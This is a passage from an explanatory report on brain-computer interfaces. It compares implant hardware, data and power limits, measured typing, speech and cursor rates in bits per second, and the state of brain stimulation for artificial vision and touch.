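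Spreading the channels out would relax this limit, since each extra square centimetre of contact allows another 40 mW. But 7.6 W would require 190 square centimetres of implant, a square about 14 cm on a side. Several smaller implants could split the power between them, and *A Multi-Site Accelerator-Rich Processing Fabric for Scalable Brain-Computer Interfacing* (2023) proposes a design that spreads computation over several sites while keeping the heating below 1 °C. The patient would then need several implantations, and with enough of them the approach would no longer be minimally invasive.

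Field signals place less load on both the electronics and the data link because they change more slowly. A surface channel sampled 2,000 times a second at 10 bits produces a tenth as much data as an N1 channel. Surface electrodes may therefore reach high channel counts sooner.

### The devices built so far

The next table compares the main devices with high electrode counts and includes the Stentrode for reference. A device can have far more electrodes than it records from at once.

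| Device | Route | Electrodes | Recorded at once | How data leaves | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Penetrating | 1,024 | 1,024 | Bluetooth, about 1 Mbit/s | People, since 2024 |
| Paradromics Connexus | Penetrating | 421 | 421 | Wired; radio planned | People, since 2025 |
| BISC | Surface | 65,536 | Up to 1,024 | Ultra-wideband, 108 Mbit/s | Pigs and monkeys |
| 5,376-channel array | Surface | At least 5,376 | 5,376 | Head-mounted system, about 100 Mbit/s | Research demonstration |
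| Precision Layer 7-T | Surface | 1,024 per film | 1,024 per film | Wired to a receiver outside the skull | People; US clearance in 2025 |
| Synchron Stentrode | Endovascular | 16 | 16 | Transmitter in the chest, tens of kbit/s | People |

Surgeons can combine Precision's films to reach 4,096 contacts. Paradromics' present clinical device has fewer channels than an earlier system the company built, which had at least 1,600 penetrating wires.

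BISC, developed at Columbia University, has by far the most electrodes (65,536), but it records from only 1,024 at once, no more than the N1. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (Jung, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a single silicon chip, 12 mm square and less than 50 micrometres thick, that lies on the brain under the dura. A 151-gram unit worn on the head powers the chip and receives its data.

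The radio determines how many of BISC's electrodes can work together. The chip samples 1,024 channels 8,475 times a second at 10 bits, and packaging with error correction raises this to 12.5 bits per sample:

1,024 × 8,475 × 12.5 = 108.48 Mbit/s

This fills the link exactly. Recording from all 65,536 electrodes at that rate would need 64 times the capacity, or about 6.9 Gbit/s. Users must therefore choose between detail and coverage. In the densest setting, 1,024 channels cover less than a square millimetre, while in the widest, 256 channels cover about 45 square millimetres. Jung and colleagues needed 16 recording sessions over eight days to map a quarter of the array at full density.

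Whether BISC's power use is acceptable also depends on which safety limit is applied. Jung and colleagues report a total below 64 mW, or up to 44 mW/cm². This meets the 50 mW/cm² guideline they chose but could exceed the 40 mW/cm² limit in *MINDFUL*, a study from the same university. Sen and colleagues put the chip's power at 52 mW, above their own halved budget of 35 mW. They also put its transmitter at 39 pJ per bit, so sending 108 Mbit/s uses about 4 mW, and a radio that used no power would save less than a tenth of the chip's total.

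BISC could probably record from more channels if it did not have to capture spikes. It samples fast enough to do so, but Jung and colleagues' experiments did not reveal large-scale spiking from the brain's surface. For several analyses, the team reduced the data to about 2,110 samples a second per channel. At that rate and with the same data packaging, the present link could carry about 4,100 channels, if the chip's amplifiers could support them.

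In one experiment, BISC recorded 256 channels from a monkey's visual cortex while the monkey looked at striped patterns whose orientation changed every 50 milliseconds. A neural network decoded the orientation from these recordings, extracting 2.27 bits per pattern, or 45 bits/s. Like the sheep result for penetrating electrodes, this is a stimulus-decoding rate. It is more than four times the 10 bits/s that Paradromics estimates for surface arrays, so that estimate looks too low, at least for a dense array over visual cortex. The penetrating array achieved a considerably higher rate, though the two experiments used different animals and tested different senses.

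In a second experiment, the monkey saw dots in different places, and a decoder located them more accurately from electrodes 28 micrometres apart than from a quarter-resolution version of the same recordings. The movement-decoding study's finding of little benefit beyond 64 contacts per square centimetre may therefore not apply to every part of the brain. Jung and colleagues leave open whether such fine spacing would also improve decoding from speech or motor areas.

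### Which targets need raw data?

A user could reach any of the proposed rates without the implant sending raw neural data out of the head. At 1,000 bits/s, Musk's second step, a user's messages would take up a thousandth of the N1's present link capacity. Even a megabit per second of intended messages would just about fit if the implant could do all the decoding. The link has to carry more data than the user's messages contain only because most decoding happens outside the head, where computers have more power.

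External decoders can usually work with spike detections or the strength of the field signal. At one bit per channel every millisecond, 10,000 channels would send 10 Mbit/s. Bluetooth would need 100 mW for that, but a link using 100 pJ per bit would need only 1 mW. A million channels would send 1 Gbit/s, which the 1.2 Gbit/s transmitter could carry on about 6 mW. Mouse-speed control, speech and even Musk's 100 bits/s therefore do not depend on a breakthrough in streaming raw data. Decoding still has to be quick, because Sen and colleagues say the delay must be below about 50 milliseconds, and ideally below 10, for control to feel natural. This rules out collecting large blocks of data to compress them more efficiently.

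Raw data is most useful when researchers do not yet know which features matter. They need it to design better decoders, find out why a decoder has become worse, and look for signals that spike detection would miss. Some of this work does not require streaming every channel at once. The N1's link could carry about five raw channels at a time, and Sen and colleagues suggest that future chips keep a raw mode alongside their normal compressed output.

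Researchers looking for a stream of intended thought faster than speech have the strongest case for collecting full raw recordings, because nobody knows what such a stream would look like. But they could do this in a laboratory with volunteers who already have wired implants, without waiting for a better radio.

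## What people with implants have achieved

The fastest anyone has sent choices through an implant is 11.32 bits/s, which Neuralink reported on 1 October 2026. The person who set that record has penetrating electrodes in the motor cortex, as do the people who set most of the other records for typing and speech. Surface and endovascular electrodes have also let paralysed people communicate, but more slowly or with more mistakes.

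### A cursor faster than a mouse

*50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that the record holder, whom Neuralink calls P15, was one of six participants who set personal bests. Three of the six beat the company's previous record of 10.39 bits/s. Neuralink's figure for able-bodied people using a mouse is 8 to 10 bits/s, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), so P15 was 13 to 42% faster. This comparison somewhat overstates the implant's advantage, because it sets the fastest participant's best score against a typical range for mouse users.

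The new scores came with new software. The signals that an electrode picks up shift from day to day, so a decoder gradually loses accuracy and the user has to recalibrate it. Neuralink's participants spent about 55 minutes a week on this. The company had collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings, most of them with no record of what the person was trying to do. Antipov describes how it used thousands of hours from each participant to train a model to identify patterns that stay stable over time, which the decoder then uses. Some participants cut their calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

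Neuralink also showed a cursor that jumps straight to the target the software predicts the person wants. This could raise scores further, though probably not much more than twofold. On the 35 × 35 grid of the company's public test, 11.32 bits/s is about one net selection every 0.9 seconds. If a person needs half a second to find each new target, as in the scalp-EEG experiment, even a cursor that arrived instantly could not exceed about 20 bits/s.

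### From words a minute to bits

Researchers report speech and typing speeds in words per minute, which can be converted to bits per second. Zheng and Meister's method, which assumes five characters per word and one bit per character, gives a low estimate. At 75 words per minute, or 1.25 words per second, the result is about 6.3 bits/s (1.25 × 5). Counting the space after each word as a sixth character raises the estimate to 7.5 bits/s.

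The other method gives an upper limit by assuming that a speaker is equally likely to say any of 125,000 words next. Each word would then carry log2(125,000), or 16.9 bits, and 75 words a minute would carry about 21 bits/s. Real speech is more predictable than that, so the true rate is much closer to the low estimate.

A cursor score resembles the upper limit because the grid lights up its targets at random. If P15 used the same grid as a keyboard, with one character in each cell, 1.1 selections a second would produce 66 characters, or about 13 words, a minute. At one bit a character, that is only 1.1 bits/s. If each cell held a common word instead, the same selections would produce 66 words a minute, provided P15 could find a word as quickly as a lit square. That is close to what the best speech implants achieve, so the cursor record of 11 bits/s and the speech records of 6 bits/s are closer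 than they look.

### Two years of speech at home

Casey Harrell has provided the fullest evidence of how a person uses a speech implant. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and his speech is very hard to understand. He joined a trial run by BrainGate, a group of US universities and hospitals that has tested implants since 2004. In 2023 a surgeon at the University of California, Davis, placed four arrays, with 256 electrodes in total, in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) describe almost two years of use in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*.

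When Harrell tries to say a sentence, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds how likely each of the 39 English speech sounds is. A language model then looks for a likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he tries to speak. When he stops, the software re-evaluates the whole sentence, which typically takes 1.8 seconds. He can correct the result with his eyes or the cursor, rate it, and have it read aloud in a synthetic copy of his former voice.

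News reports quote an accuracy of over 99% of words. That figure comes from tests in which Harrell repeated sentences from a screen while making sound, at an average of 30.6 words a minute. When he moved his face and mouth without making sound, which he found less tiring, he reached 49.7 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy.

At home he chose his own words and averaged 56 a minute over 183,060 sentences. He rated 53.3% of the sentences as exactly right, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, so about 6% of words would be wrong if mistakes were spread evenly and 53.3% of sentences had none. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult sentences, which would make the true error rate higher.

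These home results are the best evidence of the user information rate, because the messages were Harrell's own. They also show how the confirmation step that Jiang describes works in practice. Harrell often left a mostly correct sentence as it was, presumably because fixing it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

Before the implant, Harrell communicated at 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. With it he spoke at 56 words a minute, about eight times faster. The system was on for 3,800 hours, and he said nearly two million words, which takes about 580 hours at that rate. For the other 85% of the time, he was using his computer, listening or leaving the system idle. His speech averaged about 0.7 bits/s over the 3,800 hours, even though he had a faster link available throughout. Doubling his speaking rate would have saved him about 290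 hours, or 8% of the total.

The same electrodes let Harrell move a cursor by imagining hand movements. On a 14 × 14 grid, he reached 2.90 bits/s with the implant, compared with only 0.80 with an eye tracker. On a 6 × 6 grid with larger squares, he did better with the eye tracker, scoring 2.59 bits/s compared with 1.67 with the implant. He usually operated the system's own menus by gaze.

### Neuralink's speech trial

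Neuralink began publishing speech results in October 2026. *Real-Time Communication Restoration in ALS with a Fully Implanted Speech Brain-Computer Interface*, which Neuralink lists under 23 October as an item in the journal *Muscle & Nerve*, presents early data from the annual meeting of the Northeast ALS Consortium. In the first week of use, a participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and 5.8% of the words were wrong. IT之家 (2026), in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破*, reports that the trial plans to enrol about six people who have lost the ability to communicate. The trial's main outcome is harm from the device or surgery within 12 months, and speech performance is a secondary outcome.

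As 虎嗅网 points out, Neuralink hasn't said whether 75 words a minute is a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading prepared text. Harrell's speed and accuracy both changed a good deal with the way he spoke and the setting, so these details can matter a lot. If the figure is a sustained average, it is one and a half times as fast as Harrell's silent speech, with somewhat more errors. Reaching that speed in the first week, without wires through the skin, is impressive either way. It is still a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation, which is about 160 words a minute.

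In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first person with its Connexus implant had answered open-ended questions and talked with her grandchildren on a live phone call, choosing her own words.

All these systems decode attempted speech, which may be slow because the person is still trying to move a weakened mouth. Imagined speech avoids that effort. Slides that Willett (2025), a Stanford researcher, presented to the German Ethics Council list a rate of 146 words a minute, apparently for inner speech. But the vocabulary had only 50 words, and 29% of the decoded words were wrong. A choice among 50 words carries at most 5.6 bits. If each wrong word cancels a right one, as when calculating achieved bit rate, the total is under 6 bits/s. The words came nearly twice as fast as Neuralink's, though no faster than ordinary talking, but they probably conveyed no more information than Neuralink's.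 The slides also mention a password for the decoder, which would help users keep their thoughts private.

### Typing with imagined fingers

BrainGate researchers have also turned attempted finger movements into typing. The user looks at a QWERTY keyboard with 30 keys, each of which corresponds to moving one of the ten fingers up, moving it down or curling it. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* reports a top speed of 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. An earlier BrainGate system that decoded attempted handwriting reached 90 characters a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

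The faster typist was a man with a spinal cord injury who has 384 electrodes in six arrays on both sides of his brain. The other participant, who has ALS, reached 47 characters a minute, according to Smithsonian Magazine, which mixes up the two participants' conditions. The magazine puts the average texting speed of able-bodied people their age at 27 words a minute, not far above the faster typist's 22. Both participants used the system where they live.

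### Surface and endovascular results

The best-known result from surface electrodes dates from 2023, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used 253 of them to give a severely paralysed woman an on-screen avatar that spoke for her. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists its speed of 78 words a minute as a record, but the vocabulary had only 1,024 words, and about a quarter of the decoded words were wrong. In the same issue of *Nature*, a Stanford team using penetrating electrodes reported 62 words a minute, with similar accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words.

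Later work with surface implants has also shortened the delay. In 2025, Littlejohn and colleagues described a system that streams a synthetic voice while the person is still trying to speak. Card and colleagues note that people have used surface implants at home without researchers present, but they communicated by making clicks, which is slower than speech.

Stentrode users select things with clicks too. In 2021, Oxley and colleagues reported that the first two users, both with ALS, steered a cursor with an eye tracker and used the implant to click or zoom. This let them use a Windows computer for everyday tasks. With word prediction off, they typed about 14 and 20 correct characters a minute. At one bit a character, that is 0.2 to 0.3 bits/s. If all 27 characters were equally likely, it would be 1.1 to 1.6 bits/s, which fits the estimate of about 1 bit/s by Perkins and colleagues. These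 figures overstate the implant's contribution, because users chose each letter with the eye tracker and the implant only signalled when to select it.

The table shows the main results on one scale. Each team measured its own system. The speech and typing results are based on the number of correct words minus the number of wrong ones.

| Result | Electrodes | Speed | Errors | Bits/s at one bit a character | Bits/s if all options were equally likely |
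|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink cursor, P15 | Penetrating, 1,024 | about 1.1 net selections a second | Already subtracted | – | 11.3 |
| UC Davis cursor | Penetrating, 256 | about 0.4 net selections a second | Already subtracted | – | 2.9 |
| Neuralink speech | Penetrating, 1,024 | 75 words a minute | 5.8% of words | 5.5 | 19 |
| UC Davis speech, silent, prompted | Penetrating, 256 | 50 words a minute | 3.5% of words | 3.9 | 13 |
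| UC Davis speech, at home | Penetrating, 256 | 56 words a minute | at least about 6% of words | about 4 | about 14 |
| BrainGate typing | Penetrating, 384 | 22 words a minute | 1.6% of words | 1.8 | about 7 |
| San Francisco speech | Surface, 253 | 78 words a minute | about 25% of words | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Stentrode typing | Endovascular, 16 | 14–20 characters a minute | Only correct characters count | 0.2–0.3 | 1.1–1.6 |

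For BrainGate typing, the figure in the last column is based on choices among 30 keys and on the errors before the language model corrected them. All the rates in the ordinary English column are below the 13 bits/s that Bergey and DeDeo measured in conversation. The fastest is well under half of that, and Musk's first step of 100 bits/s is 18 times the fastest rate.

### How much the language model supplies

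The gap between the last two columns shows roughly how much a speech decoder relies on its language model. Picking one word out of 125,000 takes 16.9 bits, but in context a word carries only about 5 bits. A good language model can therefore supply about 12 of the 17 bits, or 70%, and the rest has to come from brain signals. The speaker still chooses the message by trying to say every word, and the model rules out words the speaker was unlikely to mean.

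The typing study allows a more direct check, because the faster typist's data include the errors made before a language model corrected the text. Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, report that the neural network's character error rate averaged 10.2%. If those errors fell at random, about 42% of five-letter words would contain at least one. At top speed, 1.6% of words in the finished text were wrong. The error rates before and after correction don't come from exactly the same sessions, but the language model must have corrected most of the words with errors.

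The errors that remain after this repair are fluent, which makes them harder to spot than spelling mistakes. A plausible wrong word can change the meaning without anyone noticing. Harrell rated one decoded sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as mostly correct. A reader who had not heard the rest of the conversation would struggle to say which part was wrong. Such errors would be more serious in instructions to an AI that acted on them at once.

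A stronger language model would also help most when people say predictable things. Names, numbers and new ideas, which are often the most important parts of an instruction, are harder to guess, so the electrodes have to carry more of the information.

### More channels or better decoding?

Results from Neuralink's users are the clearest evidence that better decoding can raise bit rates. The six participants who set personal bests in October 2026 already had their implants, so they cannot have gained electrodes. Their software had changed, though they may also have improved with practice. The first user reached a record of 9.51 bits/s with only about 15% of the electrodes (about 150) active, according to ElonX. The second user had about 400 active electrodes. P15's record is 19% higher than the first user's, which is a small gain if P15 has several times as many working electrodes.

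Harrell's accuracy on prompted sentences rose from 97% to 99% with the same four arrays, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS*. During that time, Card and colleagues replaced the neural network with a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. They didn't formally compare the two, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training data. Offline tests avoid this problem by giving every decoder the same recordings. In one such test on speech data, word errors fell from about 25% with an earlier decoder to 10% with a newer one of the same type.

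The user can contribute more than either. Harrell's speed rose from about 30 to over 50 words a minute when he switched to silent speech, without any new electrodes. The BrainGate typist's average rose from 34 to 91 characters a minute over seven sessions, while the decoder's design stayed the same and its error rate remained between 8 and 14%. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this to him learning a skill, as people do with a keyboard. Over the same weeks, the patterns in his brain activity became more compact.

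Changing the on-screen keyboard has also helped. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* lists early users of 96-electrode arrays who typed about 3 to 12 correct characters a minute by moving a cursor. One woman selected 65% more correct characters a minute with a circular keyboard than with QWERTY.

Channels still seem to matter. When Hashimoto and colleagues tested how well software could tell the typist's 30 finger movements apart, accuracy was highest with all six arrays. Signals from the arrays on the right side of his brain mainly helped distinguish one hand from the other, while signals from those on the left helped distinguish fingers and gestures. A researcher on the typing study told Smithsonian Magazine that the number and position of the sensors might partly explain why one participant typed more than twice as fast as the other. The study had only two participants,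 and they have different conditions, so nobody can separate these possible causes.

The human results suggest that a few hundred well-placed electrodes are enough for present cursor and speech rates, and that most of the documented gains within one person came from software, practice or a better task. More channels will probably help most with speech, where errors are still common outside prompted tests, and with controlling many fingers at once. They could also serve as spares when electrodes fail. But the cursor results give little reason to expect rates to rise in proportion to the number of channels.

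Neuralink hopes to build a shared model of the motor cortex that would work for a new user with little training. But according to Łysoń, models trained on several participants' combined recordings have not yet improved live control. Each person's electrodes sit in slightly different places, and the shared patterns may be too general to replace that person's own data.

### What is possible without surgery

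Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 shows how well a system with a strong language model can decode text from signals recorded outside the head. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports that nine volunteers each spent ten hours in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner, which measures the brain's weak magnetic fields, and typed about 22,000 sentences in total. The researchers trained a network to reconstruct the text from the scans and fine-tuned large language models to use the context. The system got 61% of words right on average and 78% for the best volunteer, compared with 8% for other non-invasive methods.

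Meta reports word accuracy but not typing speed, so the bit rate can only be estimated roughly. If the volunteers typed at 51 words a minute, the average in the Finnish study, their text would carry about 4.3 bits/s before errors. Since 39% of the words were wrong, subtracting one correct word for each wrong one leaves 0.9 bits/s, or 2.4 for the best volunteer. That is more than the Stentrode users' typing rate but well below the speech implants' rates. The volunteers had working hands, and a paralysed person who only attempts to type may produce weaker or less regular signals. The scalp-EEG system with flickering squares did better, at 7.9 bits/s, partly because its targets were equally likely.

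An MEG scanner is also far too large to wear, so Brain2Qwerty is not yet a substitute for an implant in daily life. Meta found that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the training data grew by the same factor, and suggests that more data alone could narrow the gap with surgical implants. Four doublings would take each volunteer from 10 hours of recording to 160. Once Harrell could start his implant without researchers, he used it for an average of 9.5 hours a day, or about 160 hours every 17 days.

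## Sending information into the brain

The people in these trials sent commands through their implants but received the answers through their eyes and ears. Merging in the stronger sense would also need electrodes that send information back by stimulating the brain. Many electrodes can both record and stimulate. But software can filter unwanted activity out of a recording, whereas a stimulating current acts on whatever tissue it passes through.

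### What a pulse of current activates

The inside of a resting neuron is electrically negative compared with the fluid around it. A negative pulse from an electrode makes that fluid more negative, which reduces the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the reduction is large enough, the neuron fires. Axons, the long fibres that carry spikes to other neurons, respond most readily, so a pulse may activate a distant neuron whose axon passes the electrode while cell bodies beside the electrode stay silent. Researchers who imaged the cortex during stimulation saw sparsely scattered active neurons, some millimetres from the electrode, even at low currents. A stronger current activates more neurons, but no setting activates only a chosen neuron.

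An electric current activates neurons near the electrode whatever they are tuned to, and the activity then spreads as these neurons excite or inhibit others. *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex* (Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin, 2018) found that a single pulse in rats evoked activity over a few millimetres. Natural activity is much more selective. *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision in Sighted and Blind Humans* (Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a letter T, which activates neurons tuned to vertical and horizontal lines.

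Engineers can shape the activated region somewhat by splitting the current between two electrodes, a technique called current steering. Two experiments in mice produced conflicting results. *Multielectrode Intracortical Microstimulation Enabled by Flexible Multishank Probes* reports that changing the ratio of the two currents shifted activity in a controlled way. *Two-Photon Imaging of Electrical Microstimulation-Induced Neuronal Activity Patterns in Mouse V1* found that steering did not separate the activity between the electrodes and mainly reduced it.

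Artificial sensations also fade if the stimulation continues. Hughes, Stieger and colleagues (2025) stimulated the visual cortex of mice for 30 seconds at a time. Inhibitory neurons tended to become more active and excitatory neurons less active, which may help explain the fading.

### Why the electrodes cannot all fire at once

Each stimulating pulse pushes charge into the tissue in one phase and draws it back in a second, because leftover charge can drive chemical reactions that damage the tissue and the electrode. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021), in *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, stimulated the visual cortex of a blind volunteer with phases of 170 microseconds. On average, an electrode needed 67 microamps to produce a phosphene, a perceived spot of light. Multiplying current by time gives about 11 billionths of a coulomb per phase,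 which was within accepted safety limits. Those limits also depend on the area of the electrode's contact with the tissue. Halving the contact's width quadruples the charge density of the same pulse, so developers cannot shrink stimulating electrodes as freely as recording ones.

Currents from different electrodes also add up. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Shape perception via a high-channel-count neuroprosthesis in monkey visual cortex*, found that the median electrode needed 23 microamps in one monkey and 50 in another. Driving all 1,024 of a monkey's electrodes at once at those levels would put 24 to 51 milliamps into the cortex. Beauchamp and colleagues used at most 5.8 milliamps on a single surface electrode.

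The main worry about large total currents is that they can start a seizure by making many neurons fire at the same time. *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness* mentions seizures, infections and system failures in its account of an early surface implant for vision. Fernández and colleagues saw no seizures in six months, but their equipment could drive at most 16 electrodes at a time.

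Firing the electrodes in turn lowers the total current but takes longer. When the researchers stimulated two electrodes 0.4 mm apart, the volunteer reliably saw two distinct spots only if the pulses came more than a quarter of a second apart. Showing five neighbouring spots separately at that pace would take over a second.

### Artificial vision with penetrating electrodes

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is laid out roughly as a map of the visual field, so experimenters can use an electrode's position to predict where its phosphene will appear. Chen and colleagues used this map to draw shapes. They implanted 1,024 electrodes in each of two macaques, including 896 in V1. The monkeys had already learned to identify letters on a screen by moving their eyes to a target. Instead of displaying a letter, the researchers then stimulated 8, 10 or 15 electrodes at once for 167 milliseconds, choosing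 electrodes whose phosphenes should form one of two letters.

One monkey chose the right letter 81% of the time and the other 71%, compared with 88% and 93% for dot patterns on a screen. Both beat chance within the first few trials with new electrode sets. When the electrodes formed no recognisable letter, the monkeys were close to guessing over the first 100 trials. They therefore probably saw something like the letters, because they could not learn to link arbitrary flashes to targets that quickly.

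The same experiments suggest a way to calibrate large implants. Activity in V4, a later visual area, closely tracked whether a monkey reported a phosphene. An implant that recorded from V4 could find the right current for each V1 electrode while the user did something else, so they wouldn't have to report what they saw for hundreds of electrodes one by one.

Fernández and colleagues studied a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years. Her array had 96 electrodes, and 88 of them produced phosphenes. She needed about two months of practice to distinguish the phosphenes from the spots of light she already saw spontaneously, as many blind people do. In later tests she could tell apart pairs of letters such as L and V more than 70% of the time, and with training she could distinguish a large O from a small one without error.

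However, when the researchers stimulated two electrodes at once, she saw a single, larger spot 76% of the time, so the electrodes did not behave like pixels. Some patterns produced the wrong shape, and many produced no recognisable letter. She did better with a camera mounted on glasses, which let her scan a scene by moving her head. She correctly identified which of four positions on a monitor held a white square in all 150 trials, and her average time fell from 8.6 to 5.4 seconds.

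Useful vision would take many more electrodes. Chen and colleagues cite simulations in which a few hundred are enough to recognise letters, while fluent reading may require thousands. Human V1 covers 25 to 30 square centimetres in each hemisphere. The volunteer's array covered a square 3.6 mm wide, so tiling V1 in one hemisphere would take about 200 arrays. Much of V1 also lies inside a deep fold that is hard to reach. Even with full coverage, the image might not be sharp. In *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects of human visual cortical stimulation*, Fine and Boynton (2024) conclude from a computer model that the organisation of the visual cortex itself is likely to limit image quality for the foreseeable future.

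### Blindsight and its rival

Neuralink's Blindsight would send images from a camera to an implant in the visual cortex. The company has not announced implanting it in anyone. In June 2025 Musk expected the first implantation within 6 to 12 months (AI Shift News, *Neuralink Blindsight*), but that period ended without one. In November 2026 he said the device was ready from an engineering standpoint and awaiting regulators (Edwards, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight*). A month later he said the first implant was coming "soon" (Delgado, 2026, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*). US regulators gave Blindsight a "breakthrough" designation in September 2024, but this only speeds up their review (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*).

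Musk has also promised sight to people who have never seen, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness*. The 96-electrode trial does not test that claim because its volunteer lost her sight as an adult.

A rival device, a wireless visual prosthesis from the Illinois Institute of Technology, is already in people. It uses a collection of small stimulators, and Rush University Medical Center announced the third implantation in October 2026. In *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, Laws (2026) reports that the team compares the vision it produces to looking through the holes of a colander. Users cannot read or recognise faces with it, but it may help them with tasks that need only crude vision.

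### Touch for a robotic arm

Touch has a similar map in the somatosensory cortex, the strip of brain that receives signals from the skin. *Advanced neuroprosthetic electrode design optimized by electromagnetic finite element simulation* traces the work from a macaque experiment in 2013 to a human experiment in 2016, and then to one in 2021 in which a person both controlled a robotic arm and received sensations from it.

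Flesher and colleagues describe that last step in *A Brain-Computer Interface That Evokes Tactile Sensations Improves Robotic Arm Control*. Their participant, a man with tetraplegia, had 64 stimulating electrodes in his somatosensory cortex. Sensors in the robotic hand controlled the stimulation, so he felt something when the hand touched an object. His median time on a standard test of moving objects fell from 20.9 seconds with vision alone to 10.2 seconds with vision and touch, mainly because he spent less time trying to grasp the objects.

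This is probably the best practical result from stimulation so far, and it needed very little information. A few bits are enough to convey whether the hand has made contact and roughly how hard it is gripping, both of which are hard to judge by sight. For someone directing an AI, a simple signal at the right moment might likewise be more useful than a detailed image.

### Stimulation from the surface and from a vein

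Surface electrodes need far more current than penetrating electrodes to produce a phosphene, a perceived spot of light. Beauchamp and colleagues used 0.7 to 5.8 milliamps, at least ten times the average for the blind volunteer's penetrating electrodes, and currents that large activate millimetres of cortex. When the researchers stimulated five electrodes together, one participant saw two large blobs instead of five spots.

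They therefore traced letters by stimulating the electrodes in sequence, much as someone might trace a letter on another person's palm. In some tests, they used current steering to make the phosphene move smoothly as stimulation passed from one electrode to the next. A blind participant with six electrodes correctly identified 37 of 40 patterns, each of which was one of four letter-like shapes. The method works with few electrodes, but it draws one line at a time. Fernández and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to show objects that move or change shape.

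The endovascular evidence concerns movement rather than sensation. In *Focal stimulation of the sheep motor cortex* (2018), Opie and colleagues stimulated the brains of sheep through a stent in a blood vessel and made face and limb muscles contract. The responses resembled those from surgically implanted electrodes and depended on how close the stent's contact was to the motor cortex. Enough current evidently crosses the vessel wall to activate a limited area. But the experiment did not measure how many sensations a person could tell apart, so it gives no basis for estimating an information rate.

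### How many bits get in

Beauchamp and colleagues also tested how fast their blind participant could recognise shapes, which makes it possible to estimate a rate. If N shapes are equally likely, the person identifies a fraction p correctly, and the errors fall evenly on the other shapes, each presentation conveys

I = log2(N) + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2[(1 − p)/(N − 1)]

bits. In the fastest test, the researchers drew lines that ran up or down, at 86 a minute, and the participant named the direction correctly 26 times out of 30. That is 0.43 bits per line, or about 0.6 bits/s. With so few trials, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.1 bits/s.

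The table applies the same formula to other tests. The last row covers a 1976 experiment by Dobelle and colleagues, in which a blind person read braille letters made of phosphenes. The calculation for that row assumes 26 equally likely letters.

| Electrodes | What the person identified | Correct | Pace | Bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating, 96, with camera | A square in one of 4 positions | 100% | One every 5.4 seconds | 0.4 |
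| Surface, 6 | A line drawn up or down | 87% | 86 a minute | 0.6 |
| Surface, 6 | One of 3 shapes | 92% | 30 a minute | 0.5 |
| Surface, 1976 | Braille letters | 85% | 30 a minute | 1.7 |

Someone reading a screen at 238 words a minute takes in about 20 characters a second, 40 times as many as the braille reader. Listening, which most blind people can already do, is also much faster than any of these tests. Current implants carry information out of the brain faster than into it, since Neuralink's cursor record is more than six times the highest rate in the table.

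As with recording, the hardware's raw capacity is far higher. Switching each of 1,024 electrodes on or off every 167 milliseconds could encode over 6,000 bits/s, but at 81% accuracy, the better monkey received about 0.3 bits per letter. A choice between two letters can't convey more than one bit, so the test may have underestimated what the monkey could distinguish, but hardly by a factor of thousands.

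Better implants could narrow the gap with natural vision, which would greatly help blind people. A sighted person would gain little from an implant that only matched a screen. High-bandwidth input would help merge humans with AI mainly if it could bypass perception and put knowledge directly into the brain.

### Why knowledge is harder to write than sensation

Experimenters can evoke a spot of light without understanding what each neuron does, because they can use the map in V1 to decide where to put the current. They have no such map for facts. The brain is thought to store a fact largely in the strengths of connections among many neurons, and these differ from one person to the next. To write a fact, experimenters would need to know which connections to change in that particular brain, and the implant would have to change them without disturbing others that share the same neurons. A current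 that activates a scattered group of cells is poorly suited to making such specific changes.

Some researchers are working on an early part of the problem, producing a chosen pattern of neural activity. *Closed-loop electrical microstimulation to create neural population activity states* (Minai, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that aims to bring a population of neurons into a target state. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* tests whether recordings from a resting monkey can predict how a pulse at one electrode will change activity across a 96-electrode array. Success would give engineers better control of neural activity, but they would still have to find out which state, if any, corresponds to knowing something new.

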